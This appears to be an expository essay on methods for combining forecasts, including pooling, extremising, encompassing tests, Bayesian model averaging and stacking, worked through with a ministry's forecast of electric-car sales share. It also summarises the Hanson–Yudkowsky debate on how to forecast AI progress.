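*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen it land heads once should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. If two people saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, the right pooled forecast is 3/4, but the linear and logarithmic pools both give 2/3.

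Extremising has worked well on political questions. Baron and colleagues used forecasts from a project that recruited more than 2,000 people to predict international events. For self-rated experts, the best value of a was 2.43, which lowered the Brier score of the average forecast from 0.187 to 0.148. For non-experts, the best value was higher, at 3.08, and the score fell from 0.196 to 0.139. These gains are somewhat overstated because Baron and colleagues chose each value using the same 80 questions they scored it on. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a related method with one adjustable parameter. It beat several widely used ways of pooling forecasts in a test with over 1,300 experts and 69 geopolitical events.

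It is less clear that extremising would help with two models. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that the right correction moves the average away from the base rate the forecasters started from, which need not be 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so if forecasters with separate evidence average 30%, the pooled forecast should usually be higher than 30%, but the standard formula would lower it. They also show that shared evidence reduces the need to extremise and can even reverse it, and note that models often pick up the same features of the data.

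A structured model and a trend line fitted to the same sales figures share much of their evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) similarly concludes that forecasts of quantities need much more extremising when they come from widely different sources than when they come from close collaborators. Choosing the extremising factor, *a*, is also a problem. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor gives the forecaster an extra degree of freedom, and without past outcomes there is little to limit it. Applying the experts' value of 2.43 to the ministry's linear pool would cut the chance of arrival before 2032 from 38% to 23%. If the doubt is about which source is right, 38% was correct and the adjustment makes the forecast worse.

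### Equal weights for the linear pool

The linear pool remains the usual choice in practice, according to a 2019 review cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). Its weights have to be chosen, as they do when averaging single numbers. Krüger proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights if the forecasts have the same expected score and every pair of them disagrees by the same amount on average. The result holds for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score, but not the logarithmic score. Two forecasts form only one pair, so they always meet the condition on disagreement. Equal weights are therefore best for one structured model and one trend line if the two are equally accurate.

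In Krüger's simulations with three forecasters and 16 past outcomes from which to estimate weights, equal weights did slightly better than estimated ones when the forecasters were equally good, and also when one was about 12% more accurate than the others. When one was about 30% more accurate, estimated weights did better, scoring 1.01 against 1.09 for equal weights (lower is better). Using the best forecaster alone also scored 1.01.

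He also pooled two real forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model. Of three weighting schemes, equal weights did worst for the current quarter and best for a year ahead, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For four exchange rates, weights that varied with how much the forecasts disagreed tended to score best, though they clearly beat equal weights only for the Canadian dollar.

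Krüger's formula implies that a new forecast improves an equally weighted pool if it is accurate enough and different enough from the existing members. A poor outlier can make a linear pool worse, because the pool includes the outlier's whole distribution. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth epidemic model with an extreme transmission rate, the linear pool for peak cases became wider and shifted towards that model's forecast. Dropping the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value before averaging improved the score on 69% of outcomes. With only a model and a trend line, this trimming would leave nothing to average.

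## The case for putting all the information in one model

Averaging finished forecasts can lose information that a single model would use. Suppose battery prices have fallen unusually far, so the ministry's structured model forecasts an electric-car share 2 percentage points above normal for next year. The trend line also forecasts 2 points above normal, because recent sales have been strong for unrelated reasons. If the two effects add up, the best forecast is 4 points above normal, but every weighted average of the two forecasts is only 2 points above.

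The economist Robert Engle and colleagues wrote in 1984 that "the best forecast is obtained by combining information sets, not forecasts from information sets" (quoted in Huang and Lee, *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, 2010). *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) explains why this holds when the process behind the data is stable. The expected value of the outcome, given all the available information, has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast made from that information. A combination of forecasts also uses only that information, so it can at best be equally accurate.

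The principle applies more directly to the ministry than to someone who averages survey answers and often sees nothing else. The ministry has both analysts' data and could add past sales to the structured model's equations.

### Encompassing tests

If the structured model already contains everything useful in the trend line, the trend line should not help to predict the model's errors. Economists then say that the model encompasses the trend line. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed a test of this for models of the whole economy. The forecaster runs the regression

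e1 = λ·f2 + u,

where e1 is the first forecast's error (the outcome minus the forecast), f2 is the second forecast and u is whatever remains unexplained. If λ is zero, the first forecast encompasses the second. If it isn't, the second contains something that the first has missed.

The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* compares two forecasts in an example with 112 quarters of artificial data. Their mean squared errors were 8.81 and 0.17. The better forecast helped explain the weaker one's errors, with a λ of 0.83 (p = 0.001). In the reverse regression, λ was 0.01 and not statistically significant (p = 0.45), so the better forecast encompassed the weaker one.

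A more accurate forecast doesn't always encompass a less accurate one. Another version of the test uses the gap between the two forecasts:

e1 = λ·(f2 − f1) + u.

For unbiased forecasts, this λ equals Bates and Granger's best weight on the second forecast. In the ministry's one-year-ahead example, where the errors had standard deviations of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.2, λ is 0.26. The model is more accurate than the trend line but doesn't encompass it. It would only if the correlation were 2/3. The test needs a fairly long record. With ten years of forecasts, the standard error of λ would be about 0.18, so the ministry would usually fail to distinguish 0.26 from zero and might wrongly drop the trend line.

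Researchers disagree about what to do when λ is not zero. Those who work on encompassing take a nonzero λ as a sign that the first model is wrong and look for what it lacks, while those who work on combination use λ as a weight. Diebold (1989), in *Forecast combination and encompassing*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. He agreed that combining information is better in principle but defended combining forecasts because a forecaster working in real time often can't rebuild the model. He also recommended more work on shrinkage, which pulls estimated weights part of the way towards values chosen in advance, such as equal weights. The ministry could combine the forecasts for this year's plan, then work out which feature of past sales the model is missing.

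### Short samples and weak predictors

Huang and Lee compared one regression on two predictors with an average of two regressions on one predictor each. The larger regression can forecast worse even when it has exactly the same form as the process that generated the data, because it has more coefficients to estimate. With k predictors, T past observations and a noise variance of σ², its expected squared error is about

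σ² × (1 + k/T).

The average suffers less from estimation error but is biased, because each small regression leaves out a predictor. If both predictors have a variance of 1, the same effect θ on the outcome and a correlation of ρ with each other, Huang and Lee's condition for a plain average to win simplifies to

σ²/T > θ² × (1 − ρ)(1 − ρ²) / (3 − ρ).

The average therefore does best when outcomes are noisy, samples are short and the predictors are closely correlated. With 100 observations and uncorrelated predictors, it does better than the single model only if the predictors together explain less than about 6% of the variation in the outcome. That threshold rises to about half if the predictors' correlation is 0.8.

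The possible gains from averaging forecasts were much smaller than the possible losses. In simulations with 100 observations and uncorrelated predictors, the average forecast had a squared error about 1.5% lower than the full regression's at best and almost three times as large at worst.

Huang and Lee also argue that the average can be more accurate even in large samples if both approaches leave out a third relevant variable. That can't be right for stable linear relationships like theirs. Given enough data, a regression on two predictors finds the best linear forecast those two can give, even when a third is missing. The average is also a linear forecast from the same two predictors, so it can't do better. In the simulations most favourable to the average, its advantage with 1,000 observations was under 0.2%, about what the remaining estimation error would produce.

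Misspecification is a bigger problem for structured models, because their equations usually have a fixed form. Adding past sales to an equation won't correct it if the form is wrong. Hendry and Clements similarly expect combining information to have a smaller advantage when the competing models use different transformations of the same variable, such as sales and the logarithm of sales.

Huang and Lee's test on real data used many weak predictors: twelve variables, such as dividend yields and interest rates, to forecast the return on US shares above the risk-free rate. For one-month-ahead forecasts from 1980 to 2003, a regression on all twelve had a squared error 5.9% higher than a forecast of the historical mean. Averaging the forecasts from twelve one-variable regressions gave a squared error 0.6% lower than the historical-mean forecast.

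This is evidence against a large unrestricted regression, but not against using one model. The average of the twelve forecasts is a single linear model whose coefficients are those of the small regressions divided by twelve. A modeller could get a similar benefit by shrinking the coefficients of the full regression towards zero.

### Structural breaks and private information

The model that fitted the past best may not forecast best after conditions change. Hendry and Clements simulated an outcome that depended equally on two unrelated variables, and fitted two models that each left one variable out. The average level of one variable then jumped by one standard deviation. The squared error was 1.28 for the model that included the shifted variable, 2.24 for the model that omitted it, and 0.95 for the average of the two forecasts. A single model with both variables would have had an error of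 about 0.19, because the variables still affected the outcome in the same way as before.

The advantage of a single model may disappear if the relationship between the causes and the outcome changes. Hendry and Clements expect combining information to beat combining forecasts when a break affects the causes, but not when it affects the equation for the outcome. They think breaks in the causes are more common because an outcome usually has many causes. For the ministry, a sudden fall in battery prices would be a break in a cause, and the structured model could account for it. But if buyers stopped responding to prices as they used to, the model might miss in the same direction year after year, and a crude forecast based on the latest sales could become more accurate. The model may have encompassed that crude forecast before the break, in which case a forecaster who relied on the encompassing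 test would already have discarded it.

Correcting a model can work better than combining it with another. The second example in Bates and Granger's 1969 paper combines a straight-line trend and an exponential trend for the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. Hendry and Clements recalculated the results for 1950 to 1965 and found a sum of squared errors of 263 for the straight line, 84 for the exponential trend, and 79 for a combination with 16% of the weight on the straight line. When they corrected each forecast for its average past error, the sum for the exponential trend alone fell to 77, and adding the corrected straight line made it worse. An exponential forecast that added expected growth to the latest actual value had a sum of 59.

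Huang and Lee quote a 1990 warning by Diebold and Pauly that collecting all the information in one place is often "either impossible or prohibitively costly". A commercial forecaster may refuse to share its data, and an experienced analyst may be unable to explain her judgement fully. Others can then use what they know only through their finished forecasts.

### Bayesian model averaging

A forecaster with several candidate models can also keep them all and use Bayesian model averaging. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, gives its formula:

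p(future | data) = Σ p(future | data, Mj) × P(Mj | data).

The sum runs over the candidate models Mj. The first term is the forecast from one model, and the second is the probability that this model is true, given the data. By Bayes' theorem, that probability is proportional to

P(Mj) × p(data | Mj),

which is the model's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data.

Economists often use model averaging to decide which variables belong in a regression. Steel describes early studies of why some countries grow faster than others, each focused on a favoured theory. Some concluded that only the quality of institutions mattered, and another that trade mattered most. Later studies that averaged over many models found that institutions, trade and geography were all important.

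The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is true, which can make the method overconfident. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster has only two models of it. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.4 and model B gives it 0.6, and the forecaster considers them equally likely at first. In 100 tosses the coin lands heads 55 times. Each head multiplies the odds on model B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The final odds are

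1.5^55 / 1.5^45 = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1,

so model B has a probability of about 98%. The forecast for the next toss is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.60. A plain average of the two models gives 0.5, which is correct.

More data makes this worse. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the method has about a 37% chance of giving one of the two wrong models a probability of at least 98%. After 10,000 tosses the chance is about 93%, because the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which tends to grow with more tosses.

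If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.6, model B would be correct and the method would work well. A typical run of 100 tosses would have 60 heads and give odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favor of model B, while the plain average would still forecast 0.5. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it isn't. Economic forecasting is rarely M-closed, since every model of an economy leaves something out.

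The forecaster could also add a third model, in which the probability of heads is unknown and might be anything from 0 to 1. The candidates then include the true value. But if all three models have equal prior probabilities, the new one gets a weight of only about 17% after 55 heads in 100 tosses, because much of its prior probability was on values that fit the data badly. If the new model is limited to values from 0.4 to 0.6, its weight rises to about 46%. Steel warns that the weights are often very sensitive to prior assumptions like this one, and that more data does not remove the problem.

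### Choosing weights for the mixture

Other methods choose weights according to how well the mixture forecasts, without asking which model is true. In *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems. Stacking leaves out each past observation in turn, fits every model to the rest and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. It then chooses the weights wj, which can't be negative and must sum to one, that maximise

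Σ log( Σ wj × p(yi | other data, Mj) ).

The outer sum runs over the observations yi and the inner sum over the models. Because the logarithm applies to the whole mixture, a model can get a large weight for covering the cases the others miss.

Neither coin model has parameters to estimate, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their forecasts. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the best mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55, which puts a weight of 75% on model B. This is still wrong, because stacking fits the weights to a chance excess of heads. But the stacked forecast gets closer to 0.5 as the number of tosses grows, unlike the forecast from Bayesian model averaging.

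*Turning Bayesian Model Averaging into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith et al., 2011) also drops the assumption that only one model is true. Its method assigns probabilities to different mixtures of the models, updates them with the data and averages the mixtures' forecasts. A reader's comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* reports that in the paper's tests this method beat ordinary Bayesian model averaging, as well as bagging and boosting, two standard machine-learning methods for combining models. Another comment suggests that a forecaster who thinks one model may really be true can give extra prior probability to mixtures containing only that model.

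The table compares the methods on the coin. For Bayesian model combination, every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first.

| Method | Forecast after 55 heads in 100 (true probability 0.5) | Forecast after 60 heads in 100 (true probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stacking | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Bayesian model combination | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

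The plain average is exactly right for the fair coin only because 0.5 happens to be halfway between the two models.

A mixture of models A and B with an unknown weight is also a single model, in which the probability of heads is an unknown number between 0.4 and 0.6. Estimating that number can be described equally well as combining two models or as adjusting one.

### Other forecasts as data

Someone who prefers a single model can go further and treat finished forecasts as data. Suppose the ministry wants to estimate the year D in which electric cars will reach half of sales. It has the structured model's date, m = 2030, and the trend line's date, t = 2040, and it assumes that

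m = D + b1 + e1,
t = D + b2 + e2.

Here b1 and b2 are the forecasts' biases. The random errors e1 and e2 are normally distributed, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of r. If the ministry has no other information about D, Bayes' theorem gives a normal distribution centred on

w·(m − b1) + (1 − w)·(t − b2).

Bates and Granger derived the same weight w for the first forecast, so their combination is equivalent to updating a particular Bayesian model. Robert Winkler published an analysis of this kind in 1981. The weights are equal if the two forecasts are unbiased and have equal standard deviations, whatever their correlation. Assuming instead that only one forecast is right gives the linear pool. Economists also build one forecast into another by using a structured economic model to set the priors for a statistical one.

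The answer depends heavily on what the ministry assumes about the errors. The table uses the 80% intervals given earlier, which are 2027–2033 for the structured model and 2034–2046 for the trend line. The second interval is twice as wide as the first, so s2 is twice s1.

| Assumption about the errors | Weight on the model | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 0.8 | 2032 | 2029–2035 |
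| Correlation of 0.5 | 1 | 2030 | 2027–2033 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 1.33 | 2027 | 2024–2029 |
| Independent, but the trend line is 4 years too late on average | 0.8 | 2031 | 2029–2034 |
| Independent, plus an unknown bias common to both, with a standard deviation of 3 years | 0.8 | 2032 | 2027–2037 |

In the last row, a bias common to both forecasts makes the interval much wider but doesn't change the weights or the median. An average of two dates can't show the wider interval by itself.

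In principle, a single model can reproduce a combination and also include biases and correlations that a simple average ignores, but the forecaster may not be able to specify them. *Dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis in time series forecasting* (McAlinn and West, 2019) extends the approach to whole probability distributions and estimates biases and correlations that change over time. Estimating them requires a series of past forecasts and outcomes.

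Without one, the ministry could estimate part of the correlation by giving both analysts the same set of simulated sales histories and battery prices and measuring how closely their forecast dates move together. This would capture errors from shared data, but not errors from something both analysts have overlooked. The ten-year gap between the forecasts is also weak evidence about r. If the forecasts are unbiased and their stated standard deviations are right, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time with independent errors, but only about 0.2% with a correlation of 0.8.

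Averaging doesn't avoid these assumptions, since any choice of weights implies something about the errors. But equal weights limit the damage from a wrong guess about r, because they always give a date between the two forecasts. If the ministry wrongly assumed that r was 0.8, it would plan for 2027, three years before the earlier forecast.

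## Arguments about trusting one model or many

Forecasters with no past forecasts to score can't estimate biases or correlations, so they must decide by argument which kind of reasoning to trust. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about this since at least 2005. In an email discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005), Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support a forecast of its date. He thought comparison worked only when past cases were almost interchangeable, and that people tended to pick analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't need such close matches, and suggested looking at earlier predictions of events that people had called unprecedented.

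### Tested concepts and changed causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in 2008, in the blog posts that make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

Drawing on research into economic growth, Hanson counted four earlier transitions to faster growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the next one resembled them, the economy would eventually double every week to every month. He thought there was a 25–50% chance that the pattern would not continue.

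Hanson defended this as a choice of abstractions, concepts that keep some details of a thing and ignore others. The right abstraction depends on the purpose. A hammer's mass and volume matter to someone packing a tool kit, while its colour and texture matter to someone hanging it on a wall. Because new abstractions are easy to invent, he wanted people to test them on familiar cases, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to remote ones. Thousands of researchers had used the concepts of growth economics for decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed many of his own.

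Yudkowsky answered that the best method depends on how well people understand the causes. Engineers can calculate a Moon rocket's path before its first launch because they understand each part precisely. For tasks that people have done many times, such as writing a textbook, past cases predict better than detailed plans. But when the underlying causes change, he thought past cases stop being a guide and the best remaining method is a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions only where the support strongly favors one side.

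His example was Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power. He would not have bet in 2008 against someone who extended that trend to 2015. But human engineers produced that growth, so he objected to extending the trend past the point where minds running a million times faster do the engineering. He was confident that progress would then speed up, but not that the doubling time would, say, halve.

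The ministry would face the same problem if its government banned new petrol cars from 2032. Ten years of sales figures would not show how buyers respond to a ban. The ministry could infer from a rough causal picture that electric cars' share would rise, but not by how much. Under Hanson's approach, it would look for models that had already worked for bans on other products.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could cite much historical evidence. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a past case in which a surface trend and a rough causal argument had conflicted. He also asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence. Hanson has still kept his view, and in *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on unvetted abstractions.

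### Reference class tennis

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. *Model Combination and Adjustment* explains the term "reference class tennis", a dispute in which each side insists that its own class is the relevant one and both may keep their original answers.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an imaginary dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that life and death alternate like waking and sleeping, so souls must survive death. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Each comparison seems obvious to the person making it, and no observation can show which similarity matters more. People who disagree about internal causes can at least derive predictions and test them.

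The same difficulty comes up in everyday forecasting. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post by an experienced tournament forecaster, discusses how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. A forecaster could estimate this from the lifespans of North Korean men his age, his close relatives, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Libya's leader after he gave up his weapons programme. The last class seems the most relevant, but Kim is its only member.

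The post also considers a six-month forecast of Tesla's share price, made when the shares cost $1,800. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so past prices were a poor guide. The forecaster began instead with a model in which prices move at random from their current level. That model determined which past data were relevant, namely how much prices fluctuate, and option prices already contain an estimate of that. The forecaster reports that, in tournaments, simply using the probabilities implied by option prices scored far better than the models some rivals built from past prices.

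In reply to the complaint about reference class tennis, Hanson said he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He preferred categories that a substantial research community had found useful on related problems. Yudkowsky also objected that a single reference class often gives a more precise answer than anyone's knowledge can support. A forecaster can meet that objection by using several classes.

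### Combining first and adjusting afterwards

Luke Muehlhauser proposed in 2013 that forecasters should combine predictions from several models and then correct the result with specific causal knowledge. His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A diner might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and the fact that she usually likes Asian food, giving more weight to whichever tends to predict her enjoyment best. If she then eats a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, just before dinner, she should expect to enjoy the meal less, whatever the combined forecast was. The adjustment is reasonable because she understands the mechanism and none of her three sources could have included its effect.

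Processor speeds are a harder test. The number of steps a processor could carry out in sequence each second grew exponentially for decades, through several changes of technology, until the trend broke in 2004. Someone extrapolating the trend before then would have expected it to survive the next change too. Someone reasoning from physics might have noticed that the energy used per step was not falling as fast as the number of steps per second was rising, and concluded that chips would overheat by around 2005.

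A reader of Muehlhauser's post suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had predicted the break in advance. A researcher working for Muehlhauser looked into it and explained in the comments that a chip's power use depends on its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. As transistors shrank, engineers lowered the voltage, which let them raise the frequency without using more power. But this also meant lowering the threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on. Each tenth of a volt cut from the threshold made transistors leak about ten times as much current when switched off. Eventually engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, so higher frequencies meant more heat.

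People in the industry knew about this long beforehand. Robert Dennard and colleagues had described the leakage in 1974, and a 1995 paper he co-wrote concluded that it would cause relatively little trouble up to 2004. The industry's 2001 roadmap listed it among problems with no known manufacturable solution, some of which threatened to halt progress between 2003 and 2005.

Yet the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 also contained frequency projections that proved far too high. The 2007 edition cut them sharply and, for the first time, cited the power limit as a reason. The roadmaps presented these figures as targets, which partly excuses the error. The researcher found many warnings that the trend might break but no predictions that it would. Other readers disagreed about what people expected at the time. One software developer remembered the limit as obvious, while another recalled a 2004 roadmap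 that went up to at least 5 gigahertz, well above the speeds then on sale.

A forecaster could therefore have used causal knowledge to identify the mechanism and roughly the right date, but not the probability that engineers would fail to find a way round the problem. Engineers partly solved a related problem, leakage through the transistor's thin insulating layer, with new materials that Intel brought to market in 2007. A forecaster who followed Muehlhauser's advice in 2001 would have had good reason to move away from the trend line, but not to abandon it. A sensible forecast might have had two peaks, one for continued growth and one for a stall. Muehlhauser also picked this example knowing how it ended, so it is weak evidence of how often such adjustments help.

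### The case for many models

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general argument for using many models in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). According to *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, which summarises the argument, sequence thinking breaks a decision into key questions, takes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking compares the conclusions of several separate perspectives and limits the influence of uncertain perspectives, however extreme their conclusions are.

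A long chain of reasoning can easily be wrong even when every step looks sound. If it has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

In *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, Karnofsky (2014) imagines Alice deciding whether to put $1,000 into a friend's plan for a new smartphone operating system. Her own guess is that the company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming worth $20 billion, which makes her stake worth $20,000 on average. She has little confidence in this estimate and could imagine the average being anywhere from $20 to $20 million. An estimate based on figures for investors like her is $1,454 after five years, and one based on the opinions of two friends is about $500.

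A plain average of the three values is about $7,300, most of it from Alice's guess. Karnofsky instead combines the three distributions with a logarithmic pool, which gives a median of $960. Raising the average of her guess to 10^50 dollars while making it much more uncertain lowers the median to $896. Making her guess more reliable, with an 80% chance that the stake is worth at least $10,000, raises the median to $6,569. In this method, a model's robustness matters more than the size of its answer. But a fragile argument can still be right, and then Alice will have given too little weight to a very large gain.

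Muehlhauser connects his proposal with Jonah Sinick's advice to rely on many weak arguments rather than one relatively strong one. If three independent pieces of evidence each double the odds of a claim, together they raise its probability from 50% to 89%. A single argument that multiplies the odds by five raises it only to 83%, and if that argument turns out to be mistaken, the probability returns to 50%.

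Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the same worry about mistaken arguments. When an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

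An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, and he put the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

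The formula works for ordinary forecasts too. The ministry's structured model, with its 80% interval of 2027 to 2033, gives a 90% chance that electric cars will reach half of sales before 2033. Suppose the ministry has 60% trust in the model and would put the chance at 40% if the model were unsound. Then

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.

This is a linear pool with 60% of the weight on the model. The hardest number to justify is the 40% chance that applies if the model is unsound. If the ministry replaced it with the trend line's probability, about 7%, the combined probability would be 57%, but a flaw in the model wouldn't make the trend line right. With no assumption about that chance, the combined probability could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

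Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters mostly for very small probabilities, and that it might move a larger estimate only from 10% to 10.001%. The change is that small when the argument is almost certainly sound. Few people would trust a model of car sales over a decade that much, so the correction to its forecasts is large.

A second model reduces doubt if it can be right when the first is wrong. If each has a 60% chance of being sound and their failures are independent, there is a 16% chance that both are unsound. If they always fail together, that chance is 40%, the same as with one model. Physicists used this approach to assess whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. They argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. They also showed that if the black holes didn't evaporate, any that could consume the Earth quickly would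 already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

### The case against averaging

Averaging a good model's forecast with a bad one's can make it less accurate. Suppose the ministry's model is sound and the true chance is 90%. Reporting the average, 70%, then has an expected Brier score of 0.13, against 0.09 for reporting 90% (lower is better). But if the model is unsound and the true chance is 40%, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.33, against 0.49 for reporting 90%. Averaging therefore worsens the expected score by 0.04 if the model is sound and improves it by 0.16 if it is unsound. With these numbers, averaging is better if the ministry thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the model is unsound.

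A forecaster who can find the errors in a model has less need to protect against them by averaging it with others. In the comments on *Multitudinous outside views*, its writer agrees that simple averages do better than single models, but thinks they do worse than working out what each model implies. Another commenter adds that the best final combination is sometimes almost entirely one model. If the ministry's trend analyst had mistakenly counted hybrids as electric cars, the remedy would be to correct the figures, not to give them half the weight.

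Supporters of averaging can reply that forecasters often overestimate how well they understand a model. The same comments describe people who forecast Covid deaths by running an epidemic model a hundred times with different transmission rates, and who get a narrow range of outcomes. The model's assumptions then fail when schools reopen, or when people see cases rising and meet less often.

Critics also object that weights replace a forecaster's judgement with a number that hides the reasoning. A forecaster who gives a model a weight of 60% may doubt its data, its equations or its author, and the number doesn't show which. This is a fair criticism of unexplained weights, but it also applies to using a single model, which amounts to giving that model a weight of 100%, usually without explanation.

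Double counting is a more serious problem. If the three pieces of evidence that together raised a claim's probability to 89% all came from the same sales figures, they should count only once, and the right probability would be 67%. Correlated errors cause the same problem when averaging numbers. Karnofsky uses the logarithmic pool partly for this reason. If three models include the same new fact, multiplying their probability densities counts it three times, while taking the geometric mean counts it once. However, the geometric mean gives too little weight to evidence that is independent. Internal adjustment can also count a fact twice, but a modeller can check the equations for the repetition.

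An averaged date also has no mechanism that anyone can inspect or correct. With a structured model, if electric cars' share of sales comes in well below forecast, the analyst can check whether battery prices or buyers' responses caused the error. Karnofsky accepts some of this, crediting sequence thinking with making assumptions transparent. He observes in GiveWell's post that people who rely on it often start with naive questions but reach a deeper understanding as they learn, while cluster thinkers often have reasonable beliefs early on but improve less.

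*Gears Level & Policy Level* makes a similar complaint about correcting one's own plans. Someone who always finishes late would do better to work out which parts of the plans usually go wrong than to multiply every estimate by a fixed factor and go on planning as before. The ministry can use the average for its decision only, and still keep the two original forecasts and examine each one's errors.

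Kokotajlo's objection to the term "outside view" also applies to how people combine forecasts. He listed methods he had heard people call outside views, including statistics on similar cases, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting claims that sound strange. He also listed things people called inside views, and Ajeya Cotra's well-known AI timelines model was on both lists. Research supports using statistics on closely similar cases, but that doesn't show that the other methods work. He was particularly critical of taking some outside views and an inside view and weighting them by intuition, and he did not think forecasting tournaments had shown this to be a good method.

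One commenter defended the term by arguing that most of these methods are alike in relying on how similar cases turned out rather than on a causal model. Even so, if forecasters have to write "I extended the sales trend" or "I deferred to a survey", others can more easily judge whether two sources are really different.

### Choosing weights and making adjustments

Several readers of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that choosing and weighting models requires a theory of when each one works, and that this theory is itself a model. A forecaster who combines many views may therefore still rely on an inside view when she chooses and weights them. Hanson accepts something close to this in *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, where he calls any rule for choosing between views a view about views. He doubts that anyone knows much about when to prefer which kind of view, and suggests doing the best one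 can with each and combining the results simply. To go further, he would look at how similar choices between methods had turned out.

This doesn't make every set of weights equally arbitrary. One reader suggested fixing the list of sources before formulating the question, so that a forecaster can't choose the ones that give the answer she wants. Doubt about the weights also doesn't have to invalidate the whole calculation. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million. In the ministry's case, someone who was only half convinced by the correction from 90% to 70% would say 80%.

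Adjusting the output after combining forecasts gives forecasters more freedom, which they can use to restore their original answer. An official who always believed in 2030 could accept the combined date of 2035, then subtract five years for an expected breakthrough in batteries. The forecast would look more objective, but the date would be the same as before. Muehlhauser gives no rule for how large an adjustment should be. Armstrong and Collopy ranked revising a finished forecast as the least useful role for judgement in their review, which is a reason to take this objection seriously.

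Structured models are open to the same abuse, because an analyst can choose assumptions that lead to the date she wants. Ord and colleagues warn that anyone who sets up a model with a desired result in mind is vulnerable to this bias. But her colleagues can check a changed assumption more easily than a shifted date. An official who put the breakthrough into the structured model would have to say how far battery prices would fall and when, and others could check that against actual prices long before 2030.

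An official who adjusts the output can follow a similar discipline by recording the size of the adjustment and the reason for it before seeing the combined date. The ministry could also publish its one-year-ahead forecasts with and without adjustments, and after several years it would know whether the adjustments had helped.

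## Tests in economics, business and epidemics

Economists, retailers and epidemiologists can compare many past forecasts with what happened. They can check whether a combined forecast beat the forecasts that went into it, and occasionally whether it beat a single larger model.

### Output growth in seven countries

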